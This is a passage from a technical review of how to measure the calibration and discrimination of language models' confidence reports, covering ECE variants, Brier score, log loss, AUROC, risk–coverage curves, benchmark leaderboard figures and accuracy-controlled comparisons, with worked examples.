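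Whether grouping hides the jump depends on where the group boundaries are. With 15 equal-width groups, 0.49 and 0.51 fall into the same group and the ECE stays at zero. With ten, a boundary at 0.5 separates them and the ECE is 0.49.

To test whether these jumps matter in practice, Chidambaram and colleagues built a version of ECE without them by adding random noise to the classifier's raw scores before converting them to probabilities. On three standard image-recognition datasets, this version gave nearly the same results as ordinary grouped ECE, so published ECE figures for image classifiers are probably not artefacts of the jumps.

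Smooth calibration error removes the jumps by changing the definition of ECE. One way to calculate ECE is to give each confidence level a weight between −1 and 1, multiply each answer's error (correctness minus confidence) by the weight for its level, and average the results. ECE is the highest average any weights can produce, which comes from using 1 where the model is underconfident and −1 where it is overconfident.

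*Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (Futami and Nitanda, 2025) defines smooth calibration error as the highest weighted average when the weights can't change faster than confidence does. The weights for two confidence levels 0.02 apart can therefore differ by at most 0.02. In the two-question case, this lowers the score for reports of 0.49 and 0.51 from about 0.5 to about 0.005, whichever question gets the higher report.

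In the twenty-question example, the best permitted weights are −1 at 0.9, −0.8 at 0.7 and −0.4 at 0.3, which give a smooth calibration error of 0.092. The smooth calibration error always lies between the size of the gap and the ECE, which are 0.07 and 0.15 here. Because the weight at 0.3 can't rise to 1, some of the underconfidence there cancels overconfidence at 0.9.

Linear programming, a standard optimization method, finds the best weights. The estimate's error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so quadrupling the number of answers halves it. This rate holds without any assumption about how accuracy varies with confidence.

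Distance from calibration is a related measure that is simpler to interpret: the smallest average change to the confidence reports that would make the model perfectly calibrated. In the two-question case it is 0.01, because moving both reports to 0.5 would calibrate the model. The distance is never larger than the ECE, because replacing each report with the true accuracy at that confidence level would also calibrate the model, and the average change would equal the ECE.

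Both measures only lightly penalize a model whose errors alternate between nearby confidence levels. That suits an evaluator who sees no meaningful difference between 0.49 and 0.51. It would be a drawback if software applied a cut-off at exactly 0.5, because the software would treat those two values differently.

### What no estimator can guarantee

ECE also can't always distinguish a well-calibrated model from a badly calibrated one, however the confidence reports are grouped. Suppose all of a model's reports are close to 0.5 and no two are identical. Each answer may have a 50% chance of being right, in which case the model is almost perfectly calibrated. Or the later decimal places of each report may determine whether the answer is right, in a pattern that looks random. Then the true accuracy at every confidence level is 0 or 1, and the squared calibration error is about 0.25.

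Both cases produce the same kind of data, so any estimator will give about the same result in both and be wrong by at least about 0.125 in one of them. Chatterjee and Barber state the general result, which they adapted from earlier work. If a model's confidence can take any value in some interval around c, then every estimator has an average error of at least c(1−c)/2 in at least one situation, however many answers the evaluator collects.

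This result matters less than it may seem to, because few people would expect accuracy to depend on the sixth decimal place of a reported confidence. An estimator can work well if accuracy changes reasonably smoothly with confidence. The result also doesn't apply to a model that uses only twenty different confidence values, because the evaluator can collect many answers at each value and measure their accuracy directly.

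Chatterjee and Barber's measure, rankECE, does not require grouping the answers. It sorts the answers by confidence, multiplies each answer's error by the next answer's error, and averages the products. Neighbours have almost the same confidence, so if the model is calibrated, their errors are unrelated and the products average about zero. If the model reports 0.9 where its accuracy is 0.7, both errors average −0.2 and the product averages 0.04, which is the squared calibration error. On average, rankECE never overestimates the true squared error, and it underestimates it only slightly unless accuracy rises and falls many times.

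In a test on four language models that classify product reviews as positive or negative, rankECE estimates from samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews came closer than grouped estimates to a reference estimate from 50,000 reviews. Using ten groups worked well for two of the models but gave inconsistent results for the other two. Using groups of about twenty answers each always gave calibration error estimates that were too high.

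RankECE also provides a test of whether a model is perfectly calibrated, but the test can miss errors that simpler measures detect. With 1,000 answers at confidence close to 0.8, the test rejects perfect calibration at the 5% level when rankECE is above about 0.008. A model would have to be overconfident by about 0.09 on every answer for its rankECE to average 0.008. The gap between average confidence and accuracy has a standard error of about 0.013 here, so it can detect much smaller uniform overconfidence. RankECE is more useful when overconfidence on some answers and underconfidence on others cancel out in the gap.

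Berta and colleagues use a different method, which they call V-ECE. They use part of the data to learn whether confidence is too high or too low at each level. For each answer in the rest of the data, they then compute confidence minus correctness if confidence at that level was too high in the first part, or correctness minus confidence if it was too low. They average these differences to estimate the calibration error.

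If other data had shown that 0.9 and 0.7 are too high and 0.3 is too low, the V-ECE estimate for the twenty questions would be (2 + 0.2 + 0.8)/20 = 0.15. If the direction at 0.7 were wrong, the estimate would fall to 0.13. Wrong directions lower the estimate on average, so V-ECE underestimates the true error in expectation, whereas ECE is usually biased upward. Berta and colleagues also prove that no unbiased estimator exists even in a very simple case.

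One study tested 17 estimators of calibration error on 176 binary classifiers. It replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones drawn from known probabilities so that the true error was known. Most estimators that used the same answers to learn accuracy and to measure the error overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of runs, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of V-ECE. But plain ECE with 15 equal-count groups tied with the standard version of V-ECE in how accurately it estimated the unsquared error overall. Estimators that reused the same answers were also better at ranking the classifiers by calibration, perhaps because a bias shared by all the classifiers barely changes their order.

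These classifiers used tabular data and were mostly well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012. Many language models have errors ten or more times larger, and the choice of estimator matters less for them. An ordinary ECE with equal-count groups, or with one group per common confidence value, is a reasonable default. The newer methods are worth using when an evaluator needs to know whether a small error is real.

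### Brier score and log loss

A model can have an ECE of zero without its confidence being useful, like the model that always reports 0.65. A proper scoring rule avoids this problem. It scores each answer separately, and the model gets its best average score by reporting its true probability of being correct.

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − correctness)². This is half of Brier's original score, so it runs from 0 to 1. If the true probability of a right answer is p and the model reports q, the expected score is

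p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the term before it is smallest when q = p. Without the squares, the rule would reward exaggeration. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 0.7 gives an expected absolute error of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives 0.30.

The three groups in the twenty-question example contribute 2.50, 1.34 and 1.16 to the sum of squares, so the Brier score is 5.00/20 = 0.250. This is poor, because a model that always reports 0.5 gets 0.25 on any set of questions.

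The score can be split to show where the problem lies:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + outcome variance

Miscalibration is the average squared distance between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, and it measures how well the reports divide the answers into more and less reliable groups. Outcome variance is a(1 − a), where a is overall accuracy. The split is exact when all the answers in a group have the same confidence. For the example, it gives:

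| Component | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.033² + 0.2 × 0.2² | 0.028 |
| Resolution | 0.5 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.017² + 0.2 × 0.15² | 0.006 |
| Outcome variance | 0.65 × 0.35 | 0.2275 |
| Brier score | 0.028 − 0.006 + 0.2275 | 0.250 |

A model with the same accuracy that always reported 0.65 would score 0.2275, because it would have neither miscalibration nor resolution. The example model does worse because its miscalibration raises its score by more than its resolution lowers it. Replacing its reports with the observed accuracies of 0.70, 0.67 and 0.50 would improve the score to 0.222, which is only slightly better than the constant report's score because the three groups have similar accuracies.

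Futami and Nitanda relate this kind of improvement to smooth calibration error. If an evaluator corrects the reports with an adjustment that changes no faster than confidence does, the best possible improvement in the Brier score is at least the square of the smooth calibration error and at most twice that error. In the example, the improvement of 0.028 lies between the limits of 0.008 and 0.184.

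Log loss is the other common proper scoring rule. It is the average of −ln(c) for right answers and −ln(1 − c) for wrong ones, where c is the reported confidence. For the twenty-question example it is 0.730, again worse than the 0.693 from reporting 0.5 on every question.

The two rules differ most when a model is wrong and almost certain. The Brier score penalizes one answer by at most 1, whereas log loss has no upper limit and is infinite for a wrong answer at confidence 1. This often matters for stated confidence. In Dai and Wang's experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong on about a fifth of the questions where it reported 100, so its log loss would be infinite.

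Log loss is infinite if a model reports 100% confidence in a wrong answer, so evaluators usually cap the reported confidence. The result then depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of cap. For example, if a model reports 100% confidence in every answer and 21% are wrong, a cap of 0.99 gives a log loss of about 0.98, while a cap of 0.999 gives about 1.45. The Brier score is therefore safer for confidence that the model states as a number. Log loss is better suited to token probabilities, particularly if a near-certain but wrong answer would do serious harm.

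Neither scoring rule can replace the calibration measures, because a score such as 0.25 could come from poor calibration, poor resolution or an accuracy near 50%. This also makes it hard to compare models that differ in accuracy, so evaluations should publish the components with the total. When groups are small, the estimates of miscalibration and resolution are both biased upward by the same amount, but the biases cancel in the Brier score because it subtracts resolution from miscalibration.

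### Intervals and sample size

A bootstrap shows how much a result depends on the particular questions in the test. The evaluator randomly draws questions from the test with replacement, until the sample is as large as the test, and recalculates the measure. After this is repeated a few thousand times, the middle 95% of the results form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

The evaluator should resample whole passages if several questions are about the same passage, and whole questions if the model answered each question several times, because answers about the same passage or question tend to be right or wrong together. To compare two models, the evaluator should use the same resamples for both and calculate the confidence interval for the difference.

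A formula gives nearly the same interval for the gap. The gap's standard error is √((Brier score − gap²)/n), which is 0.11 for the twenty-question example. The 95% interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.29, so twenty questions are too few to show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident overall. With 2,000 questions and the same proportions, the interval would be 0.05 to 0.09.

Roelofs and colleagues note that bootstrap resampling can estimate the variance of a calibration measure such as ECE, but not its bias. Each bootstrap sample adds its own chance variation to that of the original test, so its ECE tends to be even higher. Even a perfectly calibrated model will therefore usually have a bootstrap interval that excludes zero, so such an interval isn't evidence of miscalibration.

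A simulation is a better test of whether the model is miscalibrated. The evaluator keeps the model's reported confidences and randomly marks each answer right or wrong, using the reported confidence as the probability that it is right. Repeating this many times gives the range of ECEs that a perfectly calibrated model would get with the same confidences. In the twenty-question example, the simulated ECEs average 0.117, the figure mentioned earlier. If the observed ECE is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

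Detecting small calibration errors takes a lot of data. In simulations with evenly spread confidence and a 5% false-positive rate, Roelofs and colleagues needed more than 10,000 answers to detect a calibration error of 0.02. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only errors above 0.10. These figures are for RMS calibration error, and the number of answers needed will differ when confidence is distributed differently.

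An evaluator who mainly cares about one level of confidence can plan the sample size for the group of answers at that level alone. Estimating an accuracy near 0.7 to within 0.05 takes about 320 answers in the group. If the model rarely reports confidence around that level, getting that many may take thousands of questions, so a pilot run can help estimate how many answers each group will get.

### Calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam

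Humanity's Last Exam is one of the few prominent benchmarks with a public leaderboard for calibration. Phan, Gatti and colleagues introduced this test of very difficult academic questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). The current public set has 2,500 questions, about a quarter of them multiple-choice. For the leaderboard, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, Scale Labs asks models for an answer and a confidence estimate, and uses OpenAI's o3-mini to grade the answers.

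Its calibration figure is the RMS calibration error in percentage points:

100 × √(Σₖ (nₖ/n) × (confidenceₖ − accuracyₖ)²)

The calculation uses the default settings of code by Hendrycks and colleagues (2022). The leaderboard doesn't give the size of the groups, so anyone who wants to reproduce the figures needs that code. By this formula, the twenty-question example would score 17. In autumn 2026 the leaderboard included these results:

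| Model | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 |

The most accurate model on the leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. Sonnet 5.5, a newer entry, had an accuracy of 46.1% but no calibration error listed.

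These errors are far too large to result from chance variation in small groups. Even with only 100 answers per group, chance would add less than one point to an error of 38. The RMS error is also at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so it limits how high mean confidence can be. For instance, GPT-5.4 Pro's mean confidence can't have been much above 82%.

Calibration varies widely even between models of similar accuracy. The model with the lowest calibration error on the leaderboard, 20, has an accuracy of 46.5%, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's. So hard questions don't by themselves make a model badly calibrated. The fall in calibration error from above 80 to around 40 or 50 is harder to interpret, because a model that always reported 95% confidence would show a similar fall just by getting more answers right.

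The organizers' selection of questions probably also raised the calibration errors. They considered a question with a free-form answer only if several leading models had failed it. Removing the questions those models got right makes them look overconfident, even if their confidence was accurate on the full set of submissions. This can't easily explain calibration errors above 80, since a calibrated model would have made most of its mistakes at low or moderate confidence. The selection should affect later models less because it wasn't based on their answers, though they may share some of the earlier models' mistakes.

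Faulty reference answers are another likely source of error. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organization FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of the benchmark's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the benchmark's team partially replicated this finding. The organizers have since released HLE-Rolling, which they update with corrections and new questions, so its calibration figures may not be comparable with those from the original version.

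## Measuring whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Random confidence scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

The 13 right and 7 wrong answers in the twenty-question example form 13 × 7 = 91 pairs. The table compares the confidence of the right answer with that of the wrong one in each pair:

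| | 3 wrong at 0.9 | 2 wrong at 0.7 | 2 wrong at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 right at 0.9 | 21 tied | 14 higher | 14 higher |
| 4 right at 0.7 | 12 lower | 8 tied | 8 higher |
| 2 right at 0.3 | 6 lower | 4 lower | 4 tied |

The right answer has higher confidence in 36 pairs, the same confidence in 33 and lower confidence in 22. AUROC is therefore (36 + 33/2)/91 = 52.5/91 = 0.58, slightly better than guessing.

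The name is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of right answers that pass a cut-off against the share of wrong answers that pass it, as the cut-off falls from 1 to 0. In the example, 7 of the 13 right answers and 3 of the 7 wrong ones pass a cut-off of 0.8. If straight lines join the points, the area under the curve is also 0.58.

AUROC is imprecise when either right or wrong answers are scarce, however long the test is. In the example, an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.31 to 0.84. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 33 models on up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each and calculated AUROC separately for six groups of subjects. A model typically made only about 20 errors per group, and half of the 95% intervals were more than 0.2 wide. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) gives no AUROC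 when there are fewer than five right or five wrong answers. This rule excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on a set of medical exam questions because they made too few mistakes.

Pooling different tests can also inflate AUROC. If a model is more confident on an easy test than on a hard one, its confidence will separate right answers from wrong ones in the combined data even if it can't do so within either test. In *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026), a model had an AUROC of 0.82 on the pooled data but between 0.62 and 0.86 on the individual tasks. In Cacioli's data, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.71 overall, but 0.89 on applied and professional subjects and 0.49 on natural science.

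### The risk–coverage curve

AUROC doesn't show how many errors a user would avoid by ignoring the least confident answers. A risk–coverage curve does. The evaluator discards answers in order of confidence, starting with the lowest, and plots the error rate of the remaining answers against coverage. The example has three points:

| Answers kept | Coverage | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 7 of 20 | 0.35 |
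| Confidence 0.7 or higher | 80% | 5 of 16 | 0.31 |
| Confidence 0.9 | 50% | 3 of 10 | 0.30 |

Discarding the least confident half of a model's answers barely lowers the error rate when confidence is a poor guide to correctness, but can lower it steeply when confidence is more informative. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) reports an image classifier whose error rate falls from about 0.29 at full coverage to 0.06 at half coverage.

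AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, is the average error rate over all levels of coverage:

AURC = (1/n) Σᵢ (wrong answers among the i most confident)/i

The sum runs from i = 1 to n, the number of answers. For the example, AURC is 0.310 if tied answers are in random order. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the expected error rate when someone else picks the coverage at random.

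Some evaluators instead plot the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected. The area under this accuracy–rejection curve is called AUARC, and higher is better. When averaged over the same points, AUARC equals 1 − AURC (0.690 in the example). A metric's name doesn't always show whether higher or lower is better, because *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) uses "risk-coverage AUC" for an area under an accuracy curve.

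Two confidence rankings of the same answers can have equal AUROC but different AURC. Suppose a model gets two of four questions right. From most to least confident, the orders wrong, right, right, wrong and right, wrong, wrong, right both have an AUROC of 0.5, but AURC is 0.58 for the first and 0.42 for the second. This is because a wrong answer at the top raises the error rate at every level of coverage, while one at the bottom raises it only at full coverage. AURC is therefore the better choice if users will rely mainly on the most confident answers.

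### Excess area over an ideal ranking

AURC also depends heavily on accuracy, so a model with random confidence can get a better (lower) score than a less accurate model that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. A model that is right 95% of the time and assigns confidence at random has an expected AURC of 0.05. A model with the example's 65% accuracy cannot score below 0.079, even with perfect ranking.

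Geifman and colleagues proposed subtracting the AURC of the ideal ranking. In the example, an ideal ranking would have no errors among the top 13 answers. The error rate would then be 1/14, 2/15 and so on up to 7/20. These seven fractions add up to 1.57, and dividing by 20 gives the ideal AURC of 0.079. The excess AURC is 0.310 − 0.079 = 0.231. With many answers and an error rate of r, the ideal AURC is close to

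r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

This gives 0.070 for r = 0.35, so with only twenty answers it is better to use the exact sum.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) points out that excess AURC still depends on accuracy. A random ranking has an expected AURC equal to the model's error rate r, so its excess AURC is about −(1 − r) ln(1 − r). That is 0.28 for a model that is right 65% of the time and 0.05 for one that is right 95% of the time, even though both models rank their answers at random.

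*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) divides the excess by that of a random ranking, so an ideal ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1. The example scores 0.231/0.271 = 0.85. This division can change which model looks better. Geifman and colleagues report an excess AURC of 0.0042 for a classifier of house numbers with an error rate of 3.5%, and 0.0048 for a classifier of small photographs with an error rate of 6.4%. After the division, the house-number classifier scores about 0.12 and the photograph classifier about 0.08, so the photograph classifier looks better.

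### Ties

AUROC needs a stated rule for ties, because models that mostly report round numbers often give a right answer and a wrong one the same confidence. More than a third of the pairs in the twenty-question example are tied. The AUROC formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts only pairs in which the right answer has strictly higher confidence. Taken literally, it would give the example 36/91 = 0.40, which looks worse than guessing, and would give 0 to a model that always reports the same confidence. Counting each tie as half gives that model 0.5, the correct score for confidence that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

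Ties distort AURC even more. Geifman and colleagues and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) both define it for answers that all have different confidence. A program that sorts answers by confidence may leave tied ones in the order the file lists them. In the example, AURC is 0.17 if the file lists the right answers first within each tied group and 0.50 if it lists the wrong ones first.

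The solution is to spread each group's errors evenly over its answers. Two of the six answers at 0.7 are wrong, so each of the six counts as a third of an error. The result is 0.310, the average over all possible orders. The evaluator should also publish the share of tied pairs and mark the points on the curve that a cut-off can reach.

In practice there may be few such points. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied stated confidence in several versions of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight reasoning model. The stated numbers allowed between 10 and 34 cut-offs, depending on the version and whether the task was mathematics or coding. One version gave its highest confidence value to half of its coding answers, so no cut-off could select a smaller, more reliable group.

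Fan and colleagues recovered some of the lost information by averaging the numbers the model could have written, weighted by their token probabilities, instead of taking the one it wrote. This raised the original model's AUROC on mathematics from 0.64 to 0.77 without retraining. Its ECE fell only from 0.47 to 0.44, because the averages were still far too high.

Software can also create ties that the model didn't produce. The program in the first version of Cacioli's study entered a confidence of 50 whenever it couldn't find a number in the reply. It did this for 980 of the 1,500 replies from OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, and the model's AUROC was 0.53. Without those entries it was 0.80, although the remaining replies may not be typical of the full set.

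### Which decisions need true probabilities

AUROC and AURC depend only on the order of the confidence reports, so changing the numbers without changing their order affects neither. Replacing the example's 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 with the observed accuracies of 0.70, 0.67 and 0.50 lowers ECE from 0.15 to 0, while replacing them with 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 raises it to 0.33. AUROC stays at 0.58 and AURC at 0.310 in both cases.

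*Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) reports a similar result for a real correction, isotonic regression, which replaces confidence scores with values that never fall as the original score rises. It roughly halved ECE, from 0.325 to 0.164, but only moved AURC from 0.079 to 0.076. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of two answers, but it can give them the same score, and the new ties probably explain the small change in AURC.

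Temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, also preserves their order when each answer has a single probability, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes. It may change the order when each question has several options with their own probabilities. Suppose the option probabilities are 0.48, 0.48, 0.02 and 0.02 on one question and 0.46, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18 on another. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The top option's probability becomes 0.50 on the first question and 0.69 on the second, which reverses the order of the two questions.

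Ranking answers by confidence is enough for some decisions. If a reviewer has time to check 20% of a model's answers, they need only the order to choose which ones to check. Ranking is also enough if a developer uses graded answers to find a confidence cut-off that gives an acceptable error rate, provided later questions resemble the graded ones.

Confidence needs to be calibrated when a decision uses it as a probability. This applies to the doctor choosing a treatment, a program that compares two models' confidence to decide whose answer to use, and a rule that accepts answers only above a fixed probability. In the twenty-question example, a cut-off of 0.75 accepts the ten answers with confidence 0.9, although only 70% of them are right.

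Underconfidence causes the opposite problem, because a fixed cut-off then sends many correct answers to a person for review. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, GPT-6 Luna's probabilities were somewhat too low, though its ECE was only 0.049 on the Spanish version of the exam and 0.062 on the English one. A rule that sent every answer below 0.90 to a person would have sent 37 Spanish answers, of which only three were wrong, and 45 English answers, of which only four were wrong. Another model in the study, Microsoft-Decision-1, was badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.331, yet its AUROC was 0.811. It would be a poor choice for a fixed cut-off of 0.90 but a reasonable one for choosing which answers to check first.

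### When the two kinds of measure disagree

The choice of measure can change which of two models looks better. In their study of 80 models, Tao and colleagues report the following results for stated confidence on MMLU-Pro. The five models in these results all have an accuracy close to 0.79, so differences in accuracy can explain little of the disagreement between measures.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
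|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.784 | 0.112 | 0.757 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.787 | 0.131 | 0.727 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.801 | 0.149 | 0.666 |
| o3-mini | 0.797 | 0.161 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.791 | 0.176 | 0.748 |

Phi-4-mini-reasoning is better calibrated than GPT-4.1 but much worse at giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. DeepSeek-chat does well on both measures, so good calibration doesn't require poor discrimination. However, the models may not have been scored on quite the same questions, because the researchers excluded unreadable replies, which averaged 17% of the total.

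Across all 80 models, Tao and colleagues found little correlation between ECE and AUROC, and almost none when they measured confidence from hedges. The correlation for hedges is probably too low, because small models' badly formed replies raised their AUROC without making them well calibrated.

The measures can also disagree about how best to obtain confidence from a model. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three sources of confidence on the same 842 test questions, using Qwen2.5 models with at most 7 billion parameters. They measured discrimination by the resolution component of the Brier score:

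| Source of confidence | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label stated by the model | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Classifier on the model's internal states | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The stated labels have the lowest ECE but also the lowest resolution. The models were right on only 28% of these questions, and the confidence derived from the labels mostly stayed close to that average, much like the model that always reports 0.65. With 842 answers in ten groups, chance alone could produce an ECE of around 0.03, so we can't tell the first two sources apart on calibration. Agreement among samples was clearly worse calibrated, but it had the best Brier score because it gained about five times as much in resolution over the stated labels as it lost in calibration.

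## Comparing models that differ in accuracy

More accurate models can get lower calibration errors without any change in their confidence, as may have happened on Humanity's Last Exam. Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence q, and its accuracy a is lower than q. All its answers fall into one group, so

ECE = q − a

If two models always report a confidence of 0.95 and have accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, their ECEs are 0.35 and 0.15. The more accurate model scores much better, although both report the same confidence. Its Brier score is also better, at 0.18 against 0.36. For confidence q and accuracy a, the Brier score here is q² + a(1 − 2q).

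The same thing can happen when confidence varies from answer to answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider two models whose confidence has the same distribution on right answers, with mean μ₁, and the same distribution on wrong answers, with mean μ₀. If both models are overconfident in every group,

ECE = μ₀ − a(1 − μ₁ + μ₀)

With μ₁ = 0.9 and μ₀ = 0.8, every ten percentage points of extra accuracy lower the ECE by 0.09.

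ECE correctly reflects that a user who takes a confidence of 0.95 literally will be misled less by the model that is right 80% of the time. But a lower ECE doesn't mean that the more accurate model is better at judging its own answers.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 leading models by Brier score (lower is better), and the most accurate model did not come first. Several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than random guessing with calibrated confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated model can score worse than this baseline, because outcome variance raises the Brier score most at an accuracy of 50%. For example, a model that guesses among four options and always reports 0.25 scores 0.19, while a model that gets 60% right and always reports 0.6 scores 0.24.

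### Accuracy-Controlled Evaluation

Yang and colleagues propose equalizing two models' accuracy before comparing their calibration. Their framework, Accuracy-Controlled Evaluation, does this in three ways.

An instance-aligned comparison keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. A distribution-aligned comparison keeps every question but reweights one model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. If the more accurate model has accuracy a₁ and the other has a₂, the weights for the more accurate model's answers are

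right answer: a₂/a₁

wrong answer: (1 − a₂)/(1 − a₁)

Counting each right answer as 0.77 of an answer and each wrong one as 1.43 lowers accuracy in the twenty-question example from 65% to 50%. Accuracy at the three confidence levels also falls, from 0.70, 0.67 and 0.50 to 0.56, 0.52 and 0.35, and the ECE rises from 0.15 to 0.23.

In a candidate-aligned comparison, both models rate the same pool of answers, including each model's own answer, so the share of right answers is the same for both. The comparison can also show whether a model rates its own answers above better ones.

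Yang and colleagues applied all three to eight pairs of open-weight models. Three pairs consisted of a large and a small model from the same family, such as Qwen2.5 with 72 and 7 billion parameters. Each of the other five compared the same model with more and less reasoning. The questions came from five datasets, including general knowledge, expert-level multiple choice and logical puzzles. The researchers measured confidence by the models' stated numbers, P(True) and agreement among ten samples.

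Across the 40 combinations of model pair and dataset, the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE had a correlation of −0.67, with a 95% interval from −0.81 to −0.45. So the larger a model's lead in accuracy, the larger its lead in calibration tended to be. This is expected from the arithmetic, but it would also happen if more accurate models were better at judging their answers, so the correlation can't show how much of their lead in calibration is spurious. The interval is probably too narrow, because the same few models appear in many of the 40 combinations.

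The researchers then counted reversals, cases where the model with the better uncorrected score did worse after alignment. Depending on the measure and the type of alignment, reversals occurred in 0% to 53% of the comparisons between large and small models, and in up to 65% of those between more and less reasoning. Overall, 265 of the 720 comparisons (37%) were reversals. Reversals were much rarer when the two accuracies differed by less than ten percentage points.

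Many of these reversals could be due to chance. When Yang and colleagues resampled the questions, only 122 of the 265 reversals persisted in at least 95% of the resamples. They also counted a reversal as clear if the 95% interval was entirely on one side of zero before alignment and entirely on the other side after. At least one type of alignment produced a clear reversal in 26% of the 120 combinations of pair, dataset and confidence method for ECE, and in 38% for the Brier score.

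The three alignments can also disagree with each other. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41.4% right and Qwen2.5-72B got 71.7% right. The ECEs of their stated confidence were:

| Comparison | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Distribution-aligned | 0.328 | 0.400 |
| Instance-aligned | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| Candidate-aligned | 0.284 | 0.186 |

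The large model does clearly better than the other model without alignment and when both rate the same answers. It does clearly worse after reweighting, and the two are almost tied in the instance-aligned comparison. Yang and colleagues recommend reweighting by default and using the instance-aligned comparison as a check.

### What reweighting does to a calibrated model

That default is risky because it can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose, in an example not taken from their paper, that a model always reports 0.9 confidence and is right 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Reweighting it to 50% accuracy makes each right answer count as 0.56 and each wrong one as 5. The confidence is still 0.9, so the ECE rises from 0 to 0.4.

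Reweighting works as intended for the two models that always report 0.95, but it goes wrong if both models are calibrated:

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | ECE at the lower accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Always reports 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Calibrated | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Calibrated | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

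The two models in the first pair correctly come out equal. In the second pair, reweighting makes the more accurate model look badly overconfident, although neither model has any calibration error.

This happens to any calibrated model whose confidence isn't always exactly 0 or 1. Reweighting multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor at every confidence level (1/9 when accuracy goes from 90% to 50%), so accuracy drops below confidence at every level. If two models are about equally well calibrated before reweighting, it tends to favor the less accurate one, so a reversal doesn't show that the original ranking was wrong.

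The instance-aligned comparison also selects answers by whether they were right, and it can be biased in the opposite direction. If the two calibrated models' errors are independent, the models are both right or both wrong on half of the questions, and they are both right on 90% of that half. On this subset, the model that reports 0.9 has an ECE of 0, and the one that reports 0.5 has an ECE of 0.4.

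Forecasting researchers call this kind of problem the forecaster's dilemma. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated a forecaster who makes the best possible use of the available information and an "extremist" who adds 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over all cases, the first forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. But when the researchers scored only the cases with the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. Lerch and colleagues conclude that evaluators should group cases by forecast rather than by outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the same advice. Reliability diagrams already group cases this way.

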